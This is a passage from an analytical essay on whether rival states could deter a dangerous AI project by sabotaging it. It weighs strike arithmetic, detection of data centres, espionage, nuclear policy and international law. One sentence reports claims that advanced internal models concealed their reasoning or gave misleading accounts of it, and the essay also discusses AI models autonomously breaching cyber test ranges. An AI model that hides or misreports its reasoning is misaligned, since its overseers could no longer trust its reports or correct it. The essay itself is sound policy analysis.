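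As a rough guide to scale, the Ukrainian campaign hit five sites in eleven days, which is fast enough to cripple one company. At that rate, hitting a hundred sites would take more than seven months, and some of the first would be back in service before the attacker reached the last. The United States and China have far larger arsenals than Ukraine, but they would also face better defences over much longer distances.

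An attack would also have to come early. Colgan and colleagues note that running a model for users takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could run a finished system are smaller, less visible and more numerous than those that could have trained it. Once a developer has trained a dangerous model and copied it elsewhere, destroying the original site would not remove the model. The loss of computing power would still limit how many copies could run at once, which matters if the owner wants thousands of them to do AI research.

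### How much time an attack would cost

A simple formula helps distinguish delaying an AI project from disabling it. If an attack removes a share *f* of the project's computing power for *m* months, and progress is proportional to computing power, the project loses *f* × *m* months of work.

Take an illustration with invented figures. A project runs on ten equal sites, and an attack puts four of them out of action for six months. The delay is 0.4 × 6, or 2.4 months. Other combinations give the following delays, in months:

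| Share of computing power lost | Out for half a month | Out for six months | Out for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| 100% | 0.5 | 6 | 12 |

The Russian case fits the same scheme. If the strike on Sasovo disabled both of Yandex's supercomputers there, and all three of the company's machines are equally powerful, Yandex lost two thirds of its supercomputing capacity. It would then lose four months of work in a six-month outage and eight months in a year-long one. That is a severe setback for a company, but Yandex could continue its research on the remaining machine.

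How much a 2.4-month delay matters depends on the gap between the rivals, which Wildeford and Delaney think is probably only months. The attack in the illustration would cut a six-month lead to 3.6 months and a three-month lead to 0.6 months. A small gap therefore strengthens the case for MAIM even if sabotage only delays a project, because a trailing state that fears domination just needs to keep its rival from getting far ahead.

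But the respite would last only until the repairs were finished. The leader would then return to full speed, and if it had more chips than its rival, the gap would start to widen again. An intelligence recursion would make a partial delay even less reassuring. In the earlier example of a recursion with a six-month head start, a delay of 2.4 months would cut the leader's gain from five years' worth of progress to three, which might still be enough for a decisive weapon.

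Denial would therefore require repeated attacks. To keep four of the ten sites out of use, the attacker would have to strike again whenever the owner finished repairs. Even then the project would run at 60% of its former speed, so a year's work would take twenty months. Stopping the project completely would require keeping all ten sites disabled for as long as the danger lasted. Meanwhile the owner would learn from each attack and move its most important work somewhere safer.

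Abecassis has seen roughly what one would expect from this arithmetic in tabletop exercises, in which people play governments and AI companies. The American and Chinese sides often covertly sabotaged each other's projects, and both kept progressing, but more slowly. He had not yet encountered a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development. He acknowledges that the sample is small, and the results of such games depend heavily on what their designers assume about sabotage.

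The formula's largest omission, that an owner can divert computing power from customers to the project, probably makes sabotage look more effective than it is. AI companies use much of their computing power to serve customers. Suppose the project needs only five of the ten sites and customers use the rest. After losing four sites, the owner could run the project on five of the remaining six and cut service to customers. The project would lose only the time it took to move. A government that thought its survival was at stake would presumably insist on this.

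Concentration has the opposite effect. If the decisive stage of a project needs one exceptionally large site, losing that site could set the project back by far more than the site's share of the total. The attacker would have to identify that site at the right moment. Owners can also choose how much to concentrate their projects. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) calls for the United States to make its AI industry more resilient. Dispersing or burying the main sites could lower *f* considerably.

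### Cheaper break-ins

Cyberattacks might affect many sites at once, but the hardware usually survives, so the owner can recover sooner than after a missile strike. The commenter who counted dozens of campuses also argued that cyberattacks cannot reliably disable anything for more than days or weeks. If that is right, even a cyberattack that shut down an entire project would probably delay it by only weeks.

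AI could change this by making skilled attackers abundant. In December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which reports that the two OpenAI models compromised Zero Energy without human help in every completed run. Zero Energy is the hardest of AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing hacking ability, and AISI had not planted a way in for the models to find. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company only that April.

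Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the cyber test Zero Energy, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, and its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429, and the still older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. At such prices, a government could afford to attempt thousands of intrusions, and would be much less limited by how many skilled people it employed.

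Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three limits of the test: AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The lack of safeguards matters least for AI sabotage, because a determined government might obtain or build a model without them. The absence of defenders matters much more, because a company that believed it was close to superintelligence would have people watching for security alerts. In its report on Claude Mythos Preview, AISI noted that models faced no penalty in its ranges for actions that would trigger such alerts.

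In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular tested the model on real software and hardware. The model solved 39% of challenges rated hard and 63% of easy ones, compared with 17% and 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, Elite. Attacking the best-protected AI laboratories might require solving problems of that kind, although Hendrycks and colleagues would doubt that many laboratories are so well protected.

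Breaking into a network is also not enough to stop an AI project for months. Stealing a model would help a trailing state catch up but would leave the leader's project intact. To cause a lasting delay, an intruder would have to do damage that the owner could not quickly find and reverse, which is difficult if the owner has saved copies. The AISI result means that breaking in is easier, but it is little evidence about whether an intruder could do lasting damage.

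Defenders can use the same skill. In a two-week exercise, AISI staff used several frontier models to look for weaknesses in a test version of their own research platform. They found and fixed several, including a previously unknown one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. AI developers can do this with a new model before outsiders have access to it, which gives them a chance to repair their systems first. The commenter on *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* expected AI-developed defences to blunt AI-developed attacks in much the same way.

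Even so, defenders have the advantage only if they act on what they find, and repairing a working system can take longer than finding its faults. The owner also has to close every good route, because an attacker needs only one. The balance could shift with each new model, and a company that neglected its defences for a few months could become vulnerable again. Neither a state considering a bid for dominance nor its rival could be sure whether a cyberattack by the rival would succeed.

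### How mutual the vulnerability is

The United States and China can probably damage each other's AI projects, but the same attack would not set them back equally. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz and colleagues estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in their dataset and China about 15%. These figures show the imbalance only roughly, because the dataset covers only part of the world's capacity and both countries have built much more since.

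If the United States and China each destroyed the same amount of the other's computing power, the American lead would widen. Suppose the United States has 75 units and China has 15, and each destroys 6 of the other's units for six months. The United States loses 8% of its capacity, which delays its AI development by about half a month, while China loses 40% and is delayed by 2.4 months. To delay the United States by 2.4 months, China would have to destroy 30 units, five times as many as the United States did.

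This is a problem for MAIM, which depends most on the trailing state's ability to hold back the leader. If that state also has fewer chips, it needs a larger attack to have the same effect, and it suffers more from retaliation in kind. The imbalance would be smaller if American computing power were concentrated in a few very large campuses, because each successful strike would remove more of it.

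Geography also favours the United States in some respects. American bases in Japan and Guam are within reach of eastern China, while China has no bases near the American mainland. But since 2022 China has been steering new data centres towards inland regions such as Guizhou and Inner Mongolia. The United States has more to lose in Taiwan, because American AI companies depend heavily on TSMC's factories there, which are close to China. A war over the island could slow the growth of American AI even if no missile hit an American data centre.

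American companies have also built data centres abroad, and Iran's attacks in the Gulf show that countries that could not easily strike the United States can hit these sites. A rival might consider such an attack less risky than one on American soil. The attack would also achieve less, unless the company had moved an important part of its AI development to the site. The Gulf attacks disrupted Amazon's customers, but American AI development continued.

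Each country's AI development is spread across several companies, which makes it harder to sabotage. The leading American models come from private companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that compete closely and do not share their computing power. If China disabled the leading company's sites for six months, and the next company was one month behind, the United States as a whole would lose about a month. China would have to attack several companies at once to cause a longer delay. The United States would face a similar problem with Alibaba, Moonshot and other Chinese developers, although Beijing might find it easier than Washington to make companies pool their remaining chips.

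A single government-run project, like the "Manhattan Project" that Hendrycks and colleagues warn against, would be a more attractive target. It would bring talent and computing power together under one authority, so a rival would no longer have to stop several competitors at once. Their argument is therefore most persuasive when applied to the kind of project they oppose, and less so for the AI race as it stands in 2026, where an attacker could badly damage one company and delay its country's progress toward superintelligence by only weeks.

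## Could a rival recognise a threatening project in time?

An attack may only delay a large AI project, so a government has to pick the right project and the right moment. It would need to know that the project exists, how capable its AI is, and whether it is close to a dangerous step. Hendrycks and colleagues regard espionage against AI projects as relatively easy. Jason Ross Arnold, who otherwise likes their framework, disagrees in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). He argues that chips and data centres are a poor guide to progress, that progress can be sudden, that there are too many laboratories to watch, and that spying can provoke a rival.

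### Finding the data centres

A government can probably find most of the largest AI sites. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, explains that big data centres need massive chillers to stop their chips overheating, and that chillers are hard to hide. Epoch AI's researchers can estimate a site's capacity fairly precisely by comparing satellite images with permits and hardware specifications. American and Chinese intelligence agencies can presumably do at least as well.

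It is harder to be sure that a rival has no hidden sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how states could enforce an international AI agreement, concludes that outsiders could not completely rule out a hidden facility with the computing power of 100,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, though concealing one would be difficult. The study traces 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced to the companies that own them. Much of the remainder is probably traceable too, which leaves roughly a million chips unaccounted for. A hidden cluster could contain at most that many, and would probably be much smaller, because reaching the maximum would require one owner to gather nearly all the missing chips in one place.

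404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes two other limits that Epoch AI acknowledges. Epoch's researchers can miss sites below 100 megawatts, which together could hold significant computing power. Even a perfect analysis of a building may not reveal who uses it or how much, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent capacity from companies such as Oracle and Amazon, sometimes under secret arrangements.

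The second limit matters more for MAIM. An intelligence recursion would mostly consist of many copies of a model running at once, which is also how a company serves its customers, so a satellite image of the data centre would look much the same in either case.

### From computing power to capability

Hendrycks and colleagues treat computing power as the main thing to watch because they report a correlation of over 95% between the computing power behind a model and its performance on standard tests. They say the underlying relationship has held across fifteen orders of magnitude. This is good evidence that a model built with a million times more computing power will be better. It is less helpful for comparing two leading projects when one has perhaps twice the computing power of the other, because even small departures from such a long trend could outweigh that difference. The correlation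 also depends on the computing power used to build a particular model, which a satellite cannot measure.

Arnold adds that new algorithms, model architectures and ways of learning more from less data may matter as much as hardware. His example is R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek developed it with much less money and infrastructure than American companies were using for their best models, and partly credited better algorithms. The release shocked financial markets. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, which suggests that American intelligence agencies had not warned them.

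Better engineering now looks like only part of the explanation. In September 2026, three American security agencies alleged that DeepSeek had used American models to generate training data for R1, a technique known as distillation, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. A year after R1's release, Just Security also concluded that engineering alone did not explain DeepSeek's apparent efficiency.

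Arnold's point about hardware still holds under the new explanation, since an analyst counting chips would miss distillation as easily as a new algorithm. But R1 becomes a weaker example of the surprise that matters most for MAIM, which requires states to notice when a leader is pulling away. A company can use distillation to catch up with a rival without warning, but it would struggle to pull far ahead by learning from that rival's models.

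Even developers cannot reliably judge what their own models will be able to do. Abecassis points out that they have not been able to predict how good the next model will be at finding software vulnerabilities. Further training and better supporting software can also add abilities that nobody foresaw. GPT-6 Astra solved the Zero Energy cyber test, which GPT-5.6 Sol had always failed. A foreign government would usually have less information than the developer with which to forecast such a jump.

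### Models that outsiders cannot use

A rival that judged American progress by publicly released models would underestimate it. Mills (2026), in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, draws on more than two dozen sources to report that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The sources describe a debate about whether to stop releasing the most advanced models and keep them for internal use.

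Such a policy would stop rivals from measuring American progress by using the models, which is one of the easiest ways to do it. The companies might adopt the policy for safety reasons, but a suspicious government could see it as an attempt to hide a bid for dominance. Mills's sources also say that the most advanced internal models have sometimes concealed their reasoning or given misleading accounts of it. If so, a laboratory could misjudge its own models, and a spy who read all of its test results might make the same mistakes.

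But the article is also evidence of how much information gets out. More than two dozen people, some of them outside the two companies, knew about the internal debates and discussed them with a journalist. The companies also publicise some of their achievements. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped prove hundreds of other results, and OpenAI has published its record of pretraining loss.

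The Chinese government can tell from open sources alone that much stronger American models exist and roughly what they are good at. It is less likely to learn from those sources whether a laboratory has started letting the models conduct AI research on their own.

The United States has a different advantage. Arnold notes that leading Chinese companies increasingly release their models openly, so American analysts can download and test them. The tests reliably show what a company was able and willing to publish, but not what it has kept back.

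In its annual threat assessment, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) calls China the most capable competitor in AI and says China aims to displace the United States as AI leader by 2030. The section on AI doesn't estimate how close any project is to superintelligence or to automating its own research. Classified assessments may well go further, so we can infer little from this about what the agencies know. But the public assessment does not prove that they could recognise a dangerous project.

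### Spying on the laboratories

A government probably needs a source inside a laboratory, or access to its internal communications, to find out what the laboratory is doing with its computers. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that intelligence agencies need little reason to seek either, because spying on a rival's technology is their job even when the stakes are low.

Arnold thinks China can monitor American projects more easily than the United States can monitor Chinese ones. He counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models and describes their security as shockingly lax. Chinese laboratories, by contrast, have close ties to a government that can watch its citizens with few legal restrictions. The number of laboratories stretches both sides' resources, and a spy in one company may learn nothing about the others.

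While the United States leads, China's threat of sabotage matters most, and China appears to have the better view of its rival's projects. This imbalance weakens the claim that deterrence is mutual more than it weakens the case for MAIM.

There is good evidence that people take secrets out of American AI companies. In January 2026, a jury convicted the former Google engineer Linwei Ding on charges including seven counts of economic espionage for stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

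In another case, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, in October on suspicion of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The criminal complaint does not specify what he meant to do with the recordings (Tucker 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*, Associated Press). OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights. The charge is unproven, and Tucker's report does not connect it to China. Still, recordings from that room could have revealed executives' plans, which satellites cannot do.

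OpenAI said it had used its own models to trace the device and identify the employee who had planted it a few days earlier. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes another countermeasure, hiring former American intelligence staff. If such measures work, China could lose some of its access just as the models become more dangerous.

The distillation campaigns are much larger but probably reveal less about future threats. In their September advisory, the American agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models through millions of requests since at least late 2024. According to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026), the agencies thought the Chinese government was "likely" aware. CyberScoop adds that they thought Beijing tacitly encouraged the practice but did not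 direct it. Questioning a model so thoroughly reveals a great deal about what it can do. But the models CyberScoop lists were available to customers, so the campaigns would not have shown China the stronger ones still inside the laboratories.

These cases also illustrate Arnold's fourth problem. A government may spy on a laboratory to check for danger, but the same information could help it build the dangerous system first, and the victim can't easily tell which purpose the spying serves. Arnold notes that the United States and the Soviet Union gave each other's spies some leeway during the Cold War, and asks whether today's rivals would do the same.

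The response to these cases suggests that US officials are reluctant to treat spying on AI companies as a useful form of reassurance. After the OpenAI arrest, Attorney General Todd Blanche called the theft of such technology a serious threat to national security. But prosecutions and public accusations are much milder than armed retaliation. The cases give more support to Arnold's claim that espionage creates friction than to his fear that it could lead to dangerous escalation.

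### Which step should trigger sabotage?

Even a well-informed government would have to decide which development justified an attack. AI improves through many small steps, unlike a missile launch, which is a single event. Wildeford and Delaney call this problem "salami slicing", as does Abecassis. Each advance is too small to justify sabotage, but enough of them together could carry a project past any threshold the rival had in mind.

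Hendrycks and colleagues propose the intelligence recursion as a red line, an act that should trigger a response. In the comments on Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of the Hendrycks paper argues that rivals could detect and disrupt a recursion.

A recursion is a more precise threshold than "AGI", but a company could approach it gradually. In October 2026, about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed human help, so the company was clearly short of full automation. If that figure fell to 60% and then to 20%, it would be hard to say when the company crossed the threshold. A company could also say that its research was not fully autonomous because a few people had to approve the AI's plans, even if they approved every one.

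Abecassis's main objection is that this trigger comes extremely late. Once a company has AI systems that can do research without help, only a short step may separate acceptable software development from a cyberweapon that can disable a nuclear arsenal. A rival would have to spot the change and respond almost at once.

An earlier red line would give a rival more time to act but would catch more harmless projects. A model that is unusually good at programming will probably also be good at AI research, so a ban on models capable of such research might cover ordinary commercial products. Abecassis would rather limit chip production or the concentration of computing power, which outsiders can monitor more easily. He accepts that this would delay some of AI's benefits.

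Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals plenty of time. If they are right, this rules out Arnold's most extreme case, a takeoff that lasts "minutes, hours, or days", a phrase he takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. But a rival would have only the time left after it had noticed the recursion and decided to act.

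Suppose a project uses AI to make AI research ten times faster and needs six months to produce superintelligence. A rival takes two months to notice and another to confirm the finding and approve an attack. By then, the project has made two and a half years of progress at the old pace. If the attack disables 40% of the project's computing power for six months, the remaining three months of work take five, which delays superintelligence by two months. To stop the project, the rival would need an earlier warning or a much more effective attack.

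Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence does not require a precise red line. American generals have indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Laws that require "reasonable" behaviour also work without a precise threshold.

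Hendrycks and Khoja are right that vagueness about a threshold can make a cautious government stay well short of it. But their comparison with the grid is weaker, because the facts would be less clear in the case of AI. If a cyberattack blacked out several American cities, both governments would know that something serious had happened, even if they disagreed about the proper response. A Chinese government worried about a recursion might be unsure whether one had begun. Ambiguity also works better when both sides have some idea of what is forbidden, and Hendrycks and Khoja rely on continuing dialogue to clarify this. In the worst case, they write, the other side would learn from an early act of sabotage that it had crossed a line, which might work as a warning, although the first attack would come as a surprise.

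### How often an alarm would be wrong

With an unclear threshold and incomplete information, a government could raise a false alarm or miss a real threat. In Arnold's examples, the United States might see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it was surging ahead, when it was preparing a national cloud service. Or American spies might miss a new model architecture that gave China a decisive lead.

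False alarms are a particular problem if dangerous projects are rare. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that 5% of projects are dangerous, and that an intelligence agency raises an alarm about 80% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the harmless ones. Among 1,000 projects, it would raise alarms about 40 of the 50 dangerous ones and 95 of the 950 harmless ones. Only 40 of the 135 alarms, or about 30%, would be correct.

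The following table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumptions | Correct alarms per 1,000 projects | False alarms per 1,000 projects | Chance that an alarm is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| The agency detects every dangerous project | 50 | 95 | 34% |
| The false-alarm rate is 1% | 40 | 9.5 | 81% |
| The government waits for a second, independent alarm | 32 | 9.5 | 77% |
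| Only 1% of projects are dangerous | 8 | 99 | 7% |

Even an agency that never missed a dangerous project would hardly improve the odds that an alarm is correct, because most errors are false alarms about harmless projects. Waiting for a second alarm helps much more, but the government would then lose time and miss 18 of the 50 dangerous projects instead of 10. The second alarm also has to be independent, which it isn't if two agencies misread the same satellite image.

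These odds affect how much a government should be willing to risk. Let *C* be the downside of attacking, including retaliation and the risk of war, and let *H* be the harm that a successful attack on a dangerous project would prevent. If an alarm is correct 30% of the time and the attack is certain to work, attacking makes sense only when *H* is more than about 3.4 times *C*. If the attack has an even chance of working, *H* must be nearly seven times *C*.

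A government that feared for its survival might accept those terms for covert sabotage, which it could hope to carry out with few consequences for itself. A missile strike would be harder to justify, because it might start a nuclear war, which could do as much harm as the strike was meant to prevent. The calculation therefore supports Mazarr and his RAND colleagues, who doubted that intelligence on a rival's AI progress could be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Less severe actions, lower on the escalation ladder, are easier to justify. Further spying would often be the best response to a doubtful alarm, if there was time for it.

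The state under observation weighs how much holding back would reduce its risk of attack. In the original illustration, a dangerous project has an 80% chance of raising an alarm and a harmless one has a 10% chance. If the rival attacks after every alarm, the state can cut its risk of attack from 80% to 10% by holding back. The threat of attack can therefore deter even when intelligence is imperfect and most alarms are false. But if the state expects its rival to ignore alarms because 70% of them are false, it has much less reason to hold back.

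The problem would get worse if deterrence worked. Once most states had been persuaded not to start dangerous projects, a larger share of the remaining alarms would be false, as in the last row of the table. A government that attacked in response to an alarm would then usually be attacking a state that had complied.

### Using threats to see more

More openness about what happens inside data centres could reduce false alarms. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state can use the threat of sabotage to demand this openness, for instance through inspections, so that it does not have to rely on espionage alone. Abecassis calls this circular, because the threat is credible only if the state can already detect violations, which is what the openness is meant to make possible.

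He suggests that a state could escape the circle by threatening other targets, such as harmless AI projects or assets unrelated to AI. It would know where these were without inspecting anything. But this would be deterrence by punishment, and the other state would have good reason to resist it as blackmail.

The problem is not completely circular, however, because espionage already gives each side a partial view. A state could use that view to make a limited threat, obtain a little transparency in return, and then make a more precise threat. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly write that deterrence can begin with each country's own capabilities and mature into international verification. Deterrence could plausibly develop this way, but a state at the start of the process has to depend on its least reliable ways of detecting a threatening project.

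The broadest reply from MAIM's defenders is that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs are dangers of any race to superintelligence, so critics are wrong to blame MAIM for them. This is fair, because uncertainty could tempt a frightened government to strike first even if nobody had proposed a theory of AI deterrence.

But the reply does not support the claim that deterrence already exists. Whatever the reason for the poor visibility, a government considering a bid for dominance will be deterred only if it expects its rival to notice. In late 2026, it should expect a rival to notice the construction of an enormous new data centre. If a company instead switched existing chips from serving customers to automated research, the rival might not find out for months unless an insider leaked it.

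## Would leaders carry out the threat, and would it be believed?

Even if China learned in time that an American laboratory had started an intelligence recursion, and had some means of disrupting it, its political leaders would still have to order an attack on a nuclear-armed state and live with the consequences. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that a military cyber command needs little excuse to develop attacks on a rival's data centres. They are probably right, but armed forces routinely prepare for many wars that their governments never start.

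Strategists call a threat credible if its target believes that the leaders behind it would carry it out. MAIM works only if the target believes this before any attack, so doubts about China's resolve weaken deterrence even if China would carry out its threat.

### A saboteur can be deterred too

Wildeford and Delaney think the biggest problem with the threat is that the threatened state can make threats of its own. If China's leaders expected a severe American response to sabotage, they might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney cite the first Trump administration's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, which they read as declaring that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike.

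The wording is less direct than that. In the passage quoted by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, the administration said it might consider using nuclear weapons after "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", including attacks on civilian infrastructure. The passage does not mention cyberattacks, but its list of examples is open-ended. A strike that wrecked several of the largest American data centres might qualify, but an intrusion that spoiled a few weeks of one company's research almost certainly would not.

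The policy has changed little since. *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Biden administration spoke of a "narrow range" of such attacks but did not fully reject the idea. According to *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (Liang, 2026), the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, and the head of US Strategic Command confirmed in August 2026 that the declared policy would not change. They also said a coming review would recommend more options for limited nuclear use. Colby argued that political leaders with only catastrophic options would plausibly refuse to use them. He was talking about American threats, but the same doubt applies to any Chinese threat to start a war over a data centre.

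China's declared policy is much more restrictive. In its 2019 defence white paper, China promises "no first use of nuclear weapons at any time and under any circumstances" (reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Declared Nuclear Policies by NPT NWSs*, 2026). The government repeated the promise in November 2025, while American intelligence alleged that China had put missiles in a third of the silos at its new bases (Liang, *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*, 2026). Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* that China now has about 600 warheads.

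Taken at face value, these policies make sabotage riskier for China than for the United States. If an American president ordered a non-nuclear attack on a Chinese project, China's pledge would rule out a nuclear response, though he might not trust that pledge enough to risk losing a city. The United States has made no such pledge to China.

The no-first-use promise also limits what China can threaten. Delaney thinks China might consider measures ranging from cyberattacks to nuclear detonations. If Mazarr is right that only nuclear weapons could hit enough AI-related targets, China has publicly ruled out the only attack large enough.

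Leaders might be more willing to order smaller attacks, which would carry less risk of nuclear war. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Mueller writes that there is certainly some threshold below which a limited or ambiguous attack would carry little risk of a nuclear response, although neither side can be sure where it lies. As a hypothetical example, if covert sabotage reduced China's chance of being dominated by 5 percentage points and added half a point to the chance of nuclear war, Chinese leaders would have reason to order it unless they thought nuclear war more than ten times as bad as domination. If missile strikes reduced the chance of domination by 25 points but added 25 points to the chance of nuclear war, the leaders would have reason to order them only if they thought domination at least as bad as nuclear war.

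The figures are invented, but they illustrate a general problem for MAIM. The attacks leaders would most readily order are the ones a large AI project could most easily survive. Doubts about whether leaders would act weaken nuclear deterrence less because, as Mueller notes, people take even a small chance of catastrophic loss seriously. A small chance of losing some data centres for six months is much less frightening.

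Desperate governments sometimes attack stronger ones. Mueller cites Japan's decision to go to war with the United States in 1941, and he finds it plausible that Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in AI might feel similarly desperate. Delaney estimates a roughly 60% chance that China, if it expected near-total disempowerment, would take action that delayed American AI by at least six months. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect this, which makes the overall chance 42%. Because his 60% counts only attempts that succeed, he presumably thinks it somewhat more likely that China would at least try. He also thinks attacks on American soil would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan. In that case, fear of superintelligence might not be the main reason for the attack.

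### Giving the order and defending it

In the United States, the president would in practice make the decision. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war. But *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force* (D’Alessandra, 2026) explains that administrations of both parties have claimed a broad presidential right to use force without congressional approval, if doing so serves the national interest and falls short of "war in the constitutional sense". The stricter War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president to end unauthorised hostilities after sixty days.

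These rules did not stop President Trump from starting a war against Iran on 28 February 2026 without asking Congress. Within about a month, both chambers had narrowly voted down resolutions to curb it. A missile strike on China would be much harder to describe as less than war, but Congress would probably be unable to object until the missiles had landed. In China, Xi Jinping chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, and the legislature is unlikely to stop him.

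Leaders in both countries could therefore order an attack quickly, but they would find it harder to explain. The Trump administration gave shifting reasons for attacking Iran, which D'Alessandra sorts into protecting protesters, changing the regime and self-defence. The war went ahead without a settled case, which suggests that a president does not need one. But Americans had thought of Iran as an enemy for decades. A government that attacked an AI project would have to persuade its public that a company's research threatened the nation's survival, probably using intelligence it could not publish.

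Current norms also make the threat harder to carry out. Wildeford and Delaney point out that people regard training an AI model as normal and legitimate, and firing missiles at a data centre as unacceptable. For MAIM to work, they argue, governments would have to treat large training runs as acts of war. Delaney adds that cyberattacks between rivals are already common, so present norms restrain bombing far more than hacking.

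An attacker would find little support in international law. The UN Charter prohibits the threat or use of force unless the Security Council authorises it or a state is defending itself against an armed attack. The United States and some other governments also accept self-defence against an imminent attack. But the United States has never adopted the wider theory that states may use force to prevent a threat from developing, according to Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026), whose author has helped draft official justifications for the use of force.

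After Israel attacked the Osirak reactor in 1981, the United States joined a unanimous Security Council resolution condemning the raid, and argued that a country's capacity to injure or even destroy another does not by itself justify attacking it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American leaders went further and promised to take opportunities to strike at potential adversaries, according to a RAND monograph on preventive attack. But the government's legal case for invading Iraq in 2003 rested on Iraq's breach of a ceasefire resolution.

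An unfinished superintelligence could also do harm, though this is less certain than with a nuclear reactor. Hendrycks and Khoja would answer that the aggressor is the state seeking total dominance. When Mazarr and his RAND colleagues called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", Hendrycks and Khoja replied that this mistakes self-defence for aggression, because sabotage would preserve a balance of power that the other side was trying to overturn.

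This argument is morally reasonable, at least when the other side really is seeking dominance, but it has two legal weaknesses. Being in imminent danger of becoming much weaker than a rival is not the same as facing an imminent attack from it. A state must also have exhausted peaceful alternatives before using force, which would be hard to show if it had never told its rival what to stop doing.

Governments can stretch the law. In its letter to the Security Council about the 2026 war, the United States argued that it had to judge the imminence of the Iranian threat in light of "decades of malign foreign and domestic conduct". Just Security rejects that reasoning, while the State Department, in a statement quoted by The Jerusalem Post, insists that the country acted well within the recognised law on self-defence. The dispute had little effect on the decision to attack, but Spain and, at first,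 the United Kingdom restricted military cooperation to avoid complicity in a war they considered illegal. Similar objections from Japan could matter a great deal if the United States attacked Chinese data centres, because it would probably want to use its bases there. China depends less on allies for its military operations, so their disapproval would be a smaller obstacle.

### When the target belongs to a company

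Private ownership would not make a missile strike lawful. Bombing a company's data centre is a use of force against the country where it stands, and the American policy on nuclear use refers to civilian infrastructure without distinguishing by owner. The data centre may also host services for banks and hospitals, so a strike could harm many people with no part in AI research. Delaney warns that AI infrastructure is so closely tied to economic and military power that an attack on it might look more escalatory than the attacker intended.

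Private ownership complicates the accusation. China might believe that a recursion at an American laboratory was part of a national bid for dominance when the government had not ordered it and perhaps did not know about it. The United States faced a similar difficulty in its letter about Iran. It cited attacks by Hamas, Hezbollah and other groups that Iran had supported, but Just Security points out that it did not explain why these legally counted as attacks by Iran. Linking a company's research to its government's intentions could be even harder, especially as research is not an attack.

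Private ownership may make cyber sabotage easier to get away with. The United States responded mainly with sanctions after blaming North Korea for a destructive cyberattack on Sony Pictures in 2014. A government that disrupted one AI company without killing anyone could hope for a similarly mild response. But the response might be harsher, because an AI laboratory matters more to national security than a film studio does. Delaney expects that Chinese sabotage would lead Washington to take a more active part in managing the dangers of AI. China might then face the state-led project it had feared.

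### Secrecy and warning

Covert sabotage would spare leaders much of this trouble. Under American law, a president can approve a covert operation and, in the most sensitive cases, inform only a handful of members of Congress. The president doesn't have to make a public case or ask allies for help. The saboteur may also escape punishment. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Mueller observes that retaliatory threats may do very little to deter an attacker who expects to stay hidden, although attacks small enough to conceal may also achieve less.

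The victim of a hidden attack, however, learns very little from it. If a training run fails, the company may blame its own software. If it finds an intruder, it may suspect criminals or the wrong country. Even if it correctly suspects China, it can't tell whether China objects to a particular experiment, to the size of the laboratory or to American AI in general, so it doesn't know what to give up to avoid another attack.

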